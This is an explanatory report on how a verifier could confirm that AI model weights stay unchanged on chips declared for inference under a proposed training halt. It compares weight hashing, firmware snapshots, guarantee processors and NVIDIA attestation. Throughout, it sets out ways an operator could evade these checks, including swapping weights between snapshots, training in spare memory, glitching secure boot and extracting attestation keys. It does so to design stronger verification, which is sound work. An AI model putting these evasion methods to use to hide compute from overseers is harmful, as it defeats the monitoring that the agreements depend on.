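# Attesting that model weights remain unchanged on hardware declared for inference

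## What unchanged weights would prove, and how serving and training use memory

A large AI model is a very long list of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and serving, also known as inference, uses the finished weights to answer people's requests. Both jobs run on the same chips (AI accelerators, mostly GPUs). If an international agreement stopped training but left existing models in use, a country could declare a building full of GPUs to be for inference only, and other countries would want some way to check that no training happened there.

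One proposed check relies on the fact that training rewrites a model's weights, while serving only reads them. If the owner of the chips could prove that the weights in their memory never change, by fingerprinting them, locking the memory that holds them or logging every write to it, that would show that nobody is training that copy of the model. It would not rule out the many other things that could be happening on the same machine.

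### Who would need the check

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest case, a draft treaty for a coalition led by the US and China. The treaty would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ floating-point operations (FLOP, a count of arithmetic steps) and further training of existing models above $10^{23}$ FLOP, but people could keep using the models they already have. Chip monitoring would start by distinguishing inference from training. The draft defines a training run as any process that optimizes a model's parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so whether the weights changed is close to the legal question. Requiring unchanged weights would be slightly stricter than the draft, which would allow runs below $10^{22}$ FLOP without approval.

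Other proposals need similar checks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) has three goals, one of which is to show that known chips are not doing a large training run. One of its options is a secure processor that compares a chip's memory with the workload its owner declared. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals for international agreements, four of which include on-chip checks of activity. Its fallback, if no check is good enough, is to cut power to the whole facility. Reliable checks would let permitted work continue, which Koopmanschap and Barten expect to make an agreement easier to win support for.

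No agreement in force requires any of this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the international proposals were still at the conceptual or early negotiating stage, and that the EU, the US and the UK had all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves. Diplomacy since then has focused on other measures. The US-China summit of September 2026 produced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue, and President Trump told reporters that the US is "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought a mechanism for notifying incidents was possible but did not expect talks on comprehensive governance.

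In November Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. The two leaders were due to meet again in mid-December. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist.

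The technology is not ready either. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues rate rules on data-centre computation as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort.

### What sits in memory

As an example, suppose a server with eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs runs a model with 700 billion weights, each stored in one byte (8 bits). The H200 is a natural choice because, according to remarks by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent carried by AsiaOne, it was still the most advanced NVIDIA chip that China could buy under licence in November 2026. Each GPU has 141 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacked beside the processor, so the server has 1,128 GB in all. The weights fill 700 GB, which leaves 428 GB for everything else.

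When the service starts, the server copies the weights from the host computer's ordinary memory into HBM. Each request then arrives as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the GPUs run it through the model's layers by multiplying it with the weights, a process called a forward pass. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes HBM in this setting as a stable, read-only store, because the software reads the weights on every forward pass and never modifies them.

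The contents of the other 428 GB change constantly. Some of that space holds temporary results that the next layer uses and then discards. Most of the rest holds the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for text the model has already processed, so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for each new token. For example, a model with 100 layers that stores 2,048 one-byte numbers per layer for each token would need about 0.2 MB per token, so 428 GB would hold roughly two million tokens across all the users being served at once.

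The simplest check, a fingerprint of the whole memory, would not work because the fingerprint would change with every token served, whether or not the owner was honest. The verifier has to check only the part of memory that holds the weights, and the owner will know which part that is.

Training begins with the same forward pass. The software then compares the output with a target and works backwards through the layers to find, for each weight $w$, a gradient $g$: how much the error would grow if that weight went up slightly. Then it moves the weight the other way,

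$$w \leftarrow w - \eta g,$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. With a single weight of 0.50 and an input of 2, the model outputs 1.0. If the target was 1.4 and the error is the squared difference, the gradient is $2 \times (1.0 - 1.4) \times 2 = -1.6$. A step size of 0.1 moves the weight to 0.66, and the output rises to 1.32. Real training does this to billions of weights at once, many thousands of times over.

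Training therefore needs more memory than serving, because it must also store the gradients and the optimizer state, a running record used to decide how far to move each weight. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps two running averages per weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. Together, the gradients and these averages take several times as many bytes per weight as serving does.

Training the declared model in place changes its bytes. But the bytes can also change when an operator loads a newer approved version, and they can stay the same while training runs elsewhere in memory, so checking them alone doesn't show whether training took place.

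### Hashes, attestation and two complications

A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes if any bit of the data changes. Under the widely used SHA-256 function, the fingerprint of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello", which differs by one bit, begins 185f8db3. The full fingerprint is 32 bytes long whether the input is a word or 700 GB of weights, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same fingerprint. Nor can anyone work back from it to the weights. A large part of the hash's appeal is that it reveals very little, since a state may believe that the openness needed to prove compliance makes it less safe. Harack and colleagues treat this tradeoff between transparency and security as the central political challenge for some agreements.

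A Merkle tree is a tree of hashes. To build one, the owner splits the 700 GB file into 700,000 blocks of 1 MB, hashes each block, then hashes the hashes in pairs until only one, the root, remains. The root commits the owner to the entire file. To check one block against the root, the verifier needs only that block and about 20 other hashes, so spot checks require little data and computation.

Someone still has to compute the hash honestly. Remote attestation is a statement of which firmware and software a chip has loaded, signed with a key inside the chip. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a part of a processor and its memory that hardware isolates from the machine's owner. NVIDIA's version encrypts traffic between the host and the GPU, but Jain and colleagues point out that it only controls access to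 HBM and does not encrypt its contents.

Quantization means storing weights with fewer bits. The same 700-billion-weight model takes 1,400 GB at 16 bits, 700 GB at 8 and 350 GB at 4, and each version has a different hash, though users may barely notice the difference between versions. The hash also depends on the order of the bytes. CloakLM, a defence against theft, shuffles the weights and scatters them across physical memory, so a hash taken in physical order could differ between two servers with the same model. The parties would have to agree on which bytes to hash and in what order.

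An adapter is a small set of extra weights that an operator loads beside a base model to change its behaviour. Adapters are the harder of the two cases for the check, because training one reads the base weights but changes only the adapter. The 700 GB of base weights would stay bit-for-bit identical, but this would still be training under the draft treaty's definition.

### Four claims

"The weights are unchanged" can stand for at least four different claims, and it helps to keep them apart:

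1. Presence: the declared weights are in the chip's memory at the moment of the check.
2. Constancy: the weights have not changed between checks.
3. Use: the checked weights are the ones that produce the outputs.
4. Completeness: the hardware runs nothing substantial besides the declared workload.

Suppose the verifier checks the example server at noon and gets the right hash. This establishes presence, provided the server hashed its memory rather than looking up a stored answer. At 12:05 the operator moves the 700 GB of weights to the host's memory, trains something else for fifty minutes, and puts the weights back in time for the one o'clock check. The verifier gets the right hash again, but the two checks do not establish constancy.

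How much training someone could do in such a gap depends on how many chips they have. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, the H200's predecessor, would take 7.3 days to reach $10^{22}$ FLOP. The H200 has more memory but the same arithmetic speed, so the example server alone would need about two weeks. A thousand such servers, working together at the same efficiency, would need 21 minutes. They would reach $10^{24}$ FLOP, the level at which the treaty bans training outright, in about 35 hours of diverted time. An hourly check therefore looks more than frequent enough for a single server, but in a large data centre it leaves time for a run that the treaty would want to monitor.

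Suppose next that the hardware locks the memory holding the declared model, so that its weights cannot change. The operator could still load a second model into the spare 428 GB, which has room for about 400 billion 8-bit weights and a little working memory, and send every request to that model. The declared model's weights would remain unchanged, but they would not be used.

In another case, the declared model answers every request, and the verifier confirms this by recomputing a sample of the answers. At night, traffic falls and the KV cache is mostly empty, so the operator uses the free space to train a smaller model or an adapter for the declared one. Use still holds, but completeness fails because the hardware is also running training.

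Verifying a training halt would ideally mean proving completeness, that the server ran nothing but the declared serving. Constancy would then hardly matter. The case for constancy must be that it is easier to prove and that it limits the memory available for covert training. If unchanged weights occupy 700 GB the whole time, covert training has at most 428 GB of HBM, less whatever the honest service needs. The operator can partly evade this limit by keeping part of a training job in the host's memory, but that slows the training.

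*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) similarly separates checking that declared uses of AI chips are what the owner claims from ruling out undeclared uses, which include both unaccounted work in known data centres and any work in data centres that nobody has found. The four claims have no bearing on hidden data centres, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for those to fail first as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls. The claims also don't cover how a model's outputs are used after they leave the server. A model with unchanged weights can still produce rollouts, which are attempts at tasks that someone else scores and trains on.

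The draft treaty also sets a size limit, requiring monitoring for any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s. The memory limit is 1,280 GB, which one example server falls just under and two in the same building exceed.

### Who might cheat, and how

Harack and colleagues call the party that makes the claim the Prover and the party that checks it the Verifier. Under a US-China agreement, each country would be both. The problem is hard because the Prover owns the building, the power supply, the network and the host computers, and can install whatever software it likes. It may also have authority over the company that made the chips. Beijing would have less reason to trust a signature from an NVIDIA chip if Washington could order NVIDIA to sign something false, and Washington would have the same problem with a Chinese chip. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among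 the severe security challenges for on-chip verification.

Under a treaty, the software's owner is the suspect. Most commercial security assumes nearly the opposite. Jain and colleagues, for example, trust the host's operating system, drivers and serving software, and worry about outsiders who gain access to the memory. Scher and Thiergart warn that enclaves on existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

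Scher and colleagues assume that the prover is a covert adversary, one that does not want to be caught. Under this assumption, which comes from earlier work on secure chips, competent states may try to break the mechanism but would face major consequences if discovered. Even against such an adversary, the estimate they adopt is that sufficiently strong on-chip mechanisms would take two to five years to build, and they saw no significant progress in the year after that estimate appeared. Ansari argues for a matching standard, under which hardware must show evidence of tampering but need not be tamper-proof.

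Against a covert adversary, the verifier needs only a good chance of detecting a swap. If the operator swaps the weights out for one hour a day and the verifier requests a hash at 24 random moments a day, the chance that every check misses is $(23/24)^{24}$, or 36%, on the first day. After a week it is below one in a thousand. This calculation holds only if the operator cannot put the weights back between the request and the response, and if the hash comes from something other than the operator's own software.

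## Weight snapshots taken by chip firmware

One way to meet both conditions is to have the chip run the check itself. AI accelerators run firmware, low-level code that sits beneath the owner's software and controls the hardware. If the firmware hashed the weights at random moments, the operator would receive no request to react to and would play no part in computing the hash. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), the first detailed proposal for policing AI training, is built around such snapshots.

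Shavit was writing about an agreement that would allow training under agreed rules, not a halt, so much of the design is about proving what kind of training took place. The problem is easier under an agreement that permits only inference, and the paper deals with inference in a footnote.

### Snapshot, inspection, explanation

A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so the software splits the weights into shards. In the example server, each of the eight GPUs holds a shard of 87.5 GB. Under Shavit's design, the firmware has a small chance of triggering a snapshot at every clock cycle. To take a snapshot, the firmware freezes the chip, copies the shard to the host computer for the owner to store, and computes a hash of the shard. It then stores the hash in memory on the chip that only the firmware can write to. Alternatively, the chip signs the hash with its private key, sends it to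 a server that the verifier trusts, and waits for the server to acknowledge it before resuming work.

Inspectors later examine a random sample of chips, either on site or at a neutral location. They check each serial number to confirm that the owner still has the chip they asked for, read the stored hashes, and look for signs of tampering with the logging. Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited physical access could defeat the chip's protections, but expects most such attacks to leave damage that an inspector would find.

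The owner must then explain every hash. For a training run, the explanation is a transcript containing the settings, the training data in order, and copies of the weights saved along the way. Rerunning the whole transcript would take as much computation as the original training, so the verifier picks pairs of neighbouring saved copies and reruns only the steps between them. The result should closely, but not exactly, match the later copy, because the hardware's arithmetic varies slightly at random. These checks run on an isolated cluster that both sides trust, so the verifier never sees the data or the weights.

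This is the weakest part of the design, because the owner can try to invent a transcript. The simplest trick is to claim that a snapshot shows an untrained model's random starting weights. Requiring starting weights to come from a known random-number generator and a short seed would stop that. But researchers have fooled an earlier scheme of this type, and Shavit leaves a provably secure version to future work.

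### How many chips to inspect

A single incriminating snapshot is enough, so inspectors don't have to visit every chip. Shavit calculates how many they need to visit in each monitoring period. With two letters changed to avoid a clash further on, the formula is

$$s \ge \frac{\ln(1-q)}{\ln\left(1-\frac{H}{aTC}\left(1-e^{-rT_m}\right)\right)}\cdot\frac{T_m}{T}.$$

Here $s$ is the number of chips to inspect every $T_m$ days, $q$ is the desired chance of detection, $C$ is the number of chips the owner has, $H$ is the size of the training run in FLOP, $a$ is the FLOP one chip can do in a day, $T$ is the length of the run in days, and $r$ is the average number of snapshots per chip per day.

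$H/(aT)$ is the number of chips needed to finish the run in time, and dividing it by $C$ gives the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part. $1-e^{-rT_m}$ is the chance that the chip took at least one snapshot during the period. The product of these two chances is the chance that one inspection finds evidence, and the logarithms convert this into the number of inspections needed.

For example, suppose an owner has 100,000 H100s and uses some of them for a year-long run of $9.9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. At full speed the run needs 314 chips, or 0.314% of the total. With one snapshot every ten days on average, a chip has a 95% chance of recording at least one in 30 days. Each inspection then has about a 0.3% chance of finding evidence. To have a 90% chance of detecting the run, inspectors need 771 inspections a year, or about 63 every 30 days.

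Shavit gives these figures for other cases, with the same snapshot rate and chance of detection:

| Training run | FLOP | Inspections a year, 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | $3.14 \times 10^{23}$ | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| PaLM | $2.56 \times 10^{24}$ | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Chinchilla, scaled to 280 billion weights | $9.9 \times 10^{24}$ | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
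| Chinchilla, scaled to 1 trillion weights | $1.27 \times 10^{26}$ | – | 60 | 6,020 |

GPT-3, PaLM and Chinchilla are language models, and the two scaled-up versions are projections. The table has a gap because the largest run would take four years on 1,000 chips.

The owner gains little by rearranging the work. Using fewer chips for longer lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%, because the inspectors make more rounds during the longer run. Using more chips for a shorter time makes detection more likely, because the expected number of snapshots stays the same but more chips hold them.

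Shavit estimates that catching a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP among ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, would take 232,000 chip inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

Smaller runs are much harder to catch this way. Under the formula, catching runs at $10^{24}$ FLOP, the level at which the draft treaty would ban training, would require inspecting 7.6% of all chips each year. At $10^{22}$ FLOP, where the treaty would start to require approval, inspectors would have to visit every chip between seven and eight times a year.

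### The same check on an inference chip

AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and firmware has no simple way to tell which jobs it should record. Shavit describes inference as a "particularly straightforward" case, because the firmware could take a snapshot of the weights in memory and the verifier could check it afterwards. The footnote stops there, but the rest of the design suggests how it would work:

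1. When the halt begins, the owner registers a hash for each shard of each model it intends to serve.
2. At random moments, the firmware freezes the chip and hashes the memory that holds the weights. It signs the result together with the chip's serial number, the time and a running count of snapshots, so that a missing one would leave a gap.
3. The verifier looks for the hash on the registered list. If it is there, the owner has nothing to explain.
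4. If it is not, the owner must account for it, for instance by showing that the chip was restarting or loading a newly approved version.
5. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips for tampering and compare their stored logs with the ones the verifier received.

Step 3 replaces the transcript, which removes the part of Shavit's design that nobody knows how to make secure. The order of events also helps the verifier, because the owner cannot make weights trained after the list closes match anything on it. The owner doesn't need to store a copy of each snapshot, because it already has the original file.

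Another advantage is that any unregistered weights on a chip declared for inference are a problem from the first snapshot. In Shavit's version, a snapshot from early in a large run proves nothing, because the owner might have stopped before reaching the limit. The formula therefore only guarantees detection of runs that reach twice the size $H$.

The pauses would be short. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives the H100's memory bandwidth as about 3 TB per second and the bandwidth of its PCIe link to the host computer as 128 GB per second. At those speeds, reading an 87.5 GB shard inside the chip takes about 0.03 seconds, and copying it to the host takes 0.7 seconds. Hashing takes additional time, but Shavit expects the overhead to be small as long as the firmware can use the chip's main processor.

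False alarms may be more of a nuisance. A thousand of the example servers contain 8,000 GPUs, which would take 800 snapshots a day at Shavit's rate. If each server spent five minutes a week restarting, a snapshot would fall during a restart once every two or three days. The owner would need to keep a trustworthy record of restarts, or the verifier would get used to accepting explanations it couldn't check.

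### Checking some blocks, or some moments

The firmware could save time by hashing only a few randomly chosen blocks and comparing them with the registered Merkle tree. If a fraction $f$ of the blocks has changed, one random block is unchanged with probability $1-f$, and $n$ independent choices all miss the change with probability $(1-f)^n$. The chance of detection is therefore

$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

If 1% of the blocks have changed and the firmware checks 300 random blocks, it has a 95% chance of finding at least one changed block. In the example server, 1% is 7,000 of the 700,000 blocks, and the firmware would read 300 MB instead of 700 GB.

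If only one block has been altered, a check of 300 different blocks out of 700,000 has a 0.04% chance of including it. Raising that chance to 95% would mean reading 665,000 blocks, so it makes more sense to hash all 700,000, which detects the change with certainty.

A change to a single 1 MB block can matter, because the block holds a million 8-bit weights. Training only those weights still requires running the forward pass and working backwards from the error to the block. An owner could therefore use a great deal of computing on this training and leave the other 699,999 blocks unchanged.

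Whether block sampling is worth this risk depends on which processor does the hashing. A small management processor that hashed 1 GB per second would need almost a minute and a half for a full shard, but only 0.3 seconds for 300 blocks. If the GPU's main processor can do the hashing, a full hash every ten days would take so little compute that there is no good reason to accept the risk.

The same reasoning applies to time. If the memory holds other weights for a fraction $p$ of the time, $k$ snapshots at independent random moments catch this with probability

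$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

For $p$ = 5%, or 72 minutes a day, 60 snapshots give a 95% chance of catching the swapped weights at least once. One server with eight GPUs would take about 75 days to collect that many at Shavit's rate, assuming the operator swaps the weights on all eight at the same time.

Even infrequent snapshots can catch a large violation, because larger violations leave more evidence. A run of $10^{22}$ FLOP takes about 116 H100-days, however many chips share the work. At one snapshot per chip every ten days, the run would leave about 12 snapshots on average, and the chance of it leaving none is roughly one in 100,000.

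This is far better than the seven or eight inspections per chip per year that the formula gave for the same run, because here every chip sends its hashes to the verifier, who believes them. The formula counts only chips that an inspector has physically examined. How well snapshots work against small violations therefore depends mostly on how far the verifier can trust the remote reports.

### What the verifier has to trust

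The owner must be unable to replace the firmware. Many chips have secure boot, which blocks firmware that lacks the manufacturer's signature. The manufacturer would have to sign only versions that take snapshots, and the chip would have to reject older signed versions that don't. Shavit points to a precedent in the firmware that NVIDIA used to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its GPUs. An owner might also delay the update until just before an inspection, so the chip would have to prove remotely, and early, that the update was installed.

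Secure boot has known weaknesses. Petrie and Aarne describe an attack in which someone changes the chip's voltage just as it checks the signature, so that it accepts firmware it should reject. Owners who attack their own hardware are a large enough problem to need separate treatment. Shavit also raises the possibility that the manufacturer and the owner agree to build a back door into the firmware. Tamper inspections would not catch this, because the chip would be physically intact.

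The timing of snapshots has to be unpredictable. Giving each clock cycle the same fixed chance of triggering a snapshot works well, because the time since the last snapshot doesn't help predict the next one. Shavit also considers having the verifier's server request snapshots, which could reduce how often chips have to stop. But the request would pass through the owner's network, and the owner could restore the original weights before forwarding it.

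The firmware also has to find the weights. Different programs store them in different places, so the owner has to say where they are. An owner who wanted to hide a change could keep an untouched copy of the declared model there and work with another model elsewhere in memory. Shavit suggests two remedies. The firmware could record the program along with the weights, so that the verifier can work out afterwards which memory the program treated as weights. Alternatively, a server that the verifier trusts could examine and sign each program before the chip will run it, much as Apple does with iPhone apps.

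Neither remedy is ready to use. Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem how to verify a program and the locations of its model and data when the owner may be trying to disguise them. Shavit's second remedy would also burden the operator, who would need the server's approval for every update to the serving software.

### Guarantee processors and signed certificates

Later proposals try to reduce the need to trust the GPU's own firmware. The most ambitious is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a small "guarantee processor" beside the AI chip, with both inside an enclosure that detects tampering. If someone opens the enclosure, the device wipes its secret keys and can no longer sign anything. The guarantee processor would be simple enough that its full design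 could be published for rival states to examine, whereas a GPU's design is a trade secret.

Petrie and Aarne include Shavit's random snapshots among the simplest checks that such a device could support. They also consider how the GPU's memory might be read, whether by a device in a spare PCIe slot, a replacement network card, or new firmware for a management processor that is already in NVIDIA GPUs and can access all of their memory. Memory makers are also trying to build processors into HBM, and these could take the snapshots without involving the GPU.

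The verifier's device would be easiest to add to existing servers through the PCIe slot, but the data passes through several components on its way there, and a skilled owner might be able to substitute false data. The version of NVIDIA's confidential computing that Petrie and Aarne examined also blocks outside devices from reading the memory, to protect customers' secrets, so it would interfere with verification unless NVIDIA changed it.

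*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a related idea, in which chips sign certificates about their work. Protected meters on the chip measure its activity, and the chip signs the readings with its private key, as in remote attestation. The readings could show how much computing took place, whether it looked like training or inference, or more detailed facts about the model and its data. A certificate that covered only the amount of computing could not replace a weight hash, but it could reveal work that the hash misses.

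Petrie and colleagues would have each guarantee processor issue signed records, which they call receipts, for the jobs its chip had run. If the computing on the receipts added up to everything the data centre could have done, there would be no room for an undeclared job. They admit that open problems remain, such as extra computing that an owner hides in what it presents as ordinary input data.

Little of this technology exists yet. In April 2026 Ansari classed both Shavit's scheme and FlexHEG as "requires R&D", meaning plausible but without working prototypes. Petrie and Aarne do mention a FlexHEG prototype, but it measures a chip's power draw from outside the chip and does not read its memory. They also mention two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that are developing signed records of how a model was trained. EQTY's method uses keys in the processor and GPU to sign a list of the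 software and data loaded, but an owner could avoid it by running other software.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take one to four years to add new hardware to the leading chip designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stop being useful for frontier work. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts. Even then, the old chips would still work, and a state could keep some to train in secret. Changing the firmware of existing chips would be quicker, but it needs the manufacturer's help and makes the verifier depend on security features designed for other purposes.

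### What a matching hash would prove

Snapshots provide stronger evidence for presence than for the other three claims. The chip is frozen while the firmware reads the memory, so the operator cannot answer with a stored hash or quickly move the declared weights back into place. If the firmware is genuine and reads the right location, a matching snapshot shows that the declared weights were there at that moment.

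Matching snapshots show only that the weights probably stayed the same. They let the verifier limit how much of the time the operator could have swapped the weights out between snapshots. After 60 matching snapshots at random times, the verifier can be fairly confident that other weights were in that memory for no more than 5% of the time. This is good enough for most purposes, since a halt is meant to stop large amounts of training and not every brief change to memory.

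A snapshot of a model's weights does not show that this model is answering requests, since the operator could still send requests to a second model. Recording the program the chip is running would help, since the verifier could see which part of memory the program reads. But someone would again have to analyse code that the owner may have written to mislead.

The method fails on completeness because the hash of the declared weights would still match if the operator trained in the spare memory. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests this evasion strategy by running training as a second process alongside the inference.

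Hashing the rest of the memory would not solve this by itself, because the KV cache has no registered hash to match. The owner would have to give the verifier the requests being served at that moment so that it could recompute the cache. This would expose users' conversations unless it happened on a trusted cluster. Shavit's guarantee also covers only the chips that an owner puts under monitoring. Because the firmware cannot reliably recognise training, some chips would have to be exempted to do other kinds of work, and a verifier would need another way to find out what those chips were doing.

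## What NVIDIA's confidential computing report measures

Nobody sells a chip that takes Shavit's snapshots. But NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, starting with the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200), can sign a report on their own state as part of a feature called confidential computing. Customers use this feature to process private data in data centres whose operators they don't trust. It appeals to verifiers because the hardware is already installed. However, the report contains nothing about weights, so verifiers need another source for any claim about them.

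NVIDIA publishes the source code of only one component of its confidential computing system, a driver. Much of what outsiders know about the rest comes from *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* by Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), who used patents, talks and experiments on H100s to infer how the system works.

### One attestation from start to finish

According to Intel, the GPU relies on a confidential virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer whose memory the host processor isolates from the machine's owner. Intel's technology for this is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. In the example server, the confidential VM would run the serving program and pass the weights to the GPUs.

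An attestation works as follows:

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique private key into the GPU and issues a certificate for it.
2. When the GPU starts, a small security processor checks NVIDIA's signature on the next processor's firmware before letting it run, and so on along a chain.
3. The GPU and the driver inside the VM agree on a shared secret, which they use to encrypt data crossing the PCIe link.
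4. The verifier sends a fresh random number, called a nonce. The GPU must include it in the signed report, so the operator cannot send an old one.
5. The GPU returns a report with 64 records, each containing the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration.
6. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates from the signature back to NVIDIA, and asks an NVIDIA service whether any of them has been revoked.
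7. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's reference values for the relevant firmware versions and compares them with the report. If everything matches, the VM can mark the GPU as ready for work.

In commercial use, the program that checks the GPU runs inside the VM. The customer checks the VM through a separate report, signed by the Intel or AMD processor. A treaty verifier would need both reports and evidence that they came from the same server, because the operator could otherwise combine the report on an approved VM with one from an idle GPU elsewhere. The software in the VM can provide this evidence. If the processor's report shows that the VM is running approved software, and that software accepts GPU reports only over its own encrypted channel, then both reports came from the same server.

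The whole procedure depends on the GPU's private attestation key staying secret. Anyone who extracts the key can forge reports, which makes it an obvious target for a state that owns the hardware. Secure boot doesn't have this weakness because it only requires the chip to store a public key that nobody can overwrite (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*).

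### What the report covers and leaves out

The GPU's report covers:

- the GPU's identity
- its start-up firmware, known as the VBIOS
- other firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU
- its security fuses and settings

It leaves out:

- the driver itself
- the serving program
- the weights, the KV cache and everything else in HBM
- what the GPU has done since it started

NVIDIA's attestation does not check the driver directly, although *GPU Claims*, NVIDIA's list of what the check returns, includes a driver version and reference measurements for the driver. In the NVIDIA forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer describes loading a modified driver and finding that the check still passed. The reply confirms that the driver is not checked directly and explains that the "driver" values cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the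 GPU. The processor's report on the VM therefore has to cover the driver.

The report gives a verifier some information about which HBM channels work, but none about the data they hold. NVIDIA can permanently disable faulty channels by programming fuses in the chip, and it warns in an advisory that this changes the measurements and causes attestation to fail with older drivers.

The verifier also cannot tell how heavily the GPU has been used. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) points out that the H100 has no sealed log of its use. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that full confidential mode also turns off the GPU's performance counters, because they could leak information about a customer's work. The signed activity readings that O'Gara and colleagues propose would need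 those counters, or something like them. A developer mode leaves the counters on, but a GPU in that mode fails attestation.

### HBM and GPU links in three generations

Since Hopper, NVIDIA has released two GPU generations, Blackwell and Rubin. They improve the protection of data moving between GPUs, but NVIDIA's documents don't describe any measurement of the model weights.

| | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200) | Rubin (NVL72) |
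|---|---|---|---|
| Measures the contents of HBM | No | No | None described |
| Encrypts HBM | No | Not stated | Unclear |
| Encrypts links between GPUs | No | Yes, with recent drivers | Yes |

On Hopper, a firewall prevents the host from reading a protected region that can take up about 90% of the GPU's memory. Gu and colleagues explain that NVIDIA leaves that region unencrypted because it considers opening the chip package and probing the wires between the processor and HBM highly impractical for an attacker. A state checking another state's compliance might not want to make that assumption.

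Among Blackwell GPUs, release notes from NVIDIA (2025) describe encrypted memory traffic only for the RTX PRO 6000, a card with external memory, and not for the B200, the data-centre model. StorageReview reports that the rack-scale version of Rubin, which joins 72 GPUs, encrypts data in transit on every bus. This does not establish whether Rubin encrypts data stored in HBM.

Encrypting HBM would make physical tampering harder, but it wouldn't stop training. The GPU would encrypt new weights just as readily as old ones.

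The links matter because the example model needs at least five GPUs, and Hopper's usual confidential mode gives each VM only one. The operator would have to use another mode, which gives one VM all eight GPUs in an air-cooled server but leaves the links between them unencrypted. The GPUs exchange intermediate results over these links during every forward pass. Someone who could alter that traffic could change the model's answers without changing any weights, which would undermine the claim of use.

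Blackwell GPUs, unlike the H200, have dedicated hardware for encrypting NVLink connections, but software support came later. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe an encrypted mode for up to eight GPUs in August 2025, but the release notes from the same month still allowed only one GPU per VM. A user in the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* later reported running eight B200s with full link encryption.

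### The cost for serving

Speed doesn't seem to be a major obstacle for ordinary serving. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin et al., 2024) tested language models and found minimal overhead inside the GPU, with the main bottleneck in moving data between the host and the GPU. Several of the researchers work for Phala Network, which sells confidential computing, so an independent measurement would be useful. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises that a whole Rubin rack performs nearly as well with encryption as without it.

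The Hopper result makes sense because the GPU computes on unencrypted memory and serving moves little data between the host and the GPU. A prompt of 10,000 tokens takes up about 40 KB if each token is a four-byte number. The weights are far larger, but they cross the link only once, when the service starts. If encryption slowed each GPU's link to 4 GB per second (an illustrative figure), loading an 87.5 GB shard would take 22 seconds. Operators who regularly move the KV cache to the host's memory would face this kind of delay more often.

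A model with 1.4 trillion 8-bit weights would not fit in the example server, so it would have to run across at least two. Operators normally speed up traffic between servers by letting the network card read GPU memory directly, but the release notes list this feature as incompatible with confidential computing. The eight-GPU Hopper mode cannot replace its encryption keys while running, so a long-running service must occasionally restart its VM, and a verifier would need to expect these restarts.

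### From an approved program to unchanged weights

The hardware doesn't measure the weights, but it can show which program is handling them. If the verifier has approved a program that hashes the weights when it loads them and never writes to them afterwards, evidence that this program is running is indirect evidence that the weights haven't changed.

This starts with the host processor. As the VM boots, the processor hashes each piece of software and adds the result to a protected register. If the register holds $R$ and the next component has hash $m$, the new value is

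$$R' = H(R \,\|\, m),$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining the two values end to end. Software can add to the register but cannot set it to a chosen value, so the final value identifies everything loaded and the order in which it loaded. The processor signs this value together with the verifier's nonce.

The serving program then reads the 700 GB of weights, computes their Merkle root and checks that the verifier has approved it. It can also add the root to a register, so that the root appears in the processor's signed report. The hardware only records the number the program supplies and does not measure the weights itself, so a program that recorded the approved root but loaded different weights would produce the same value.

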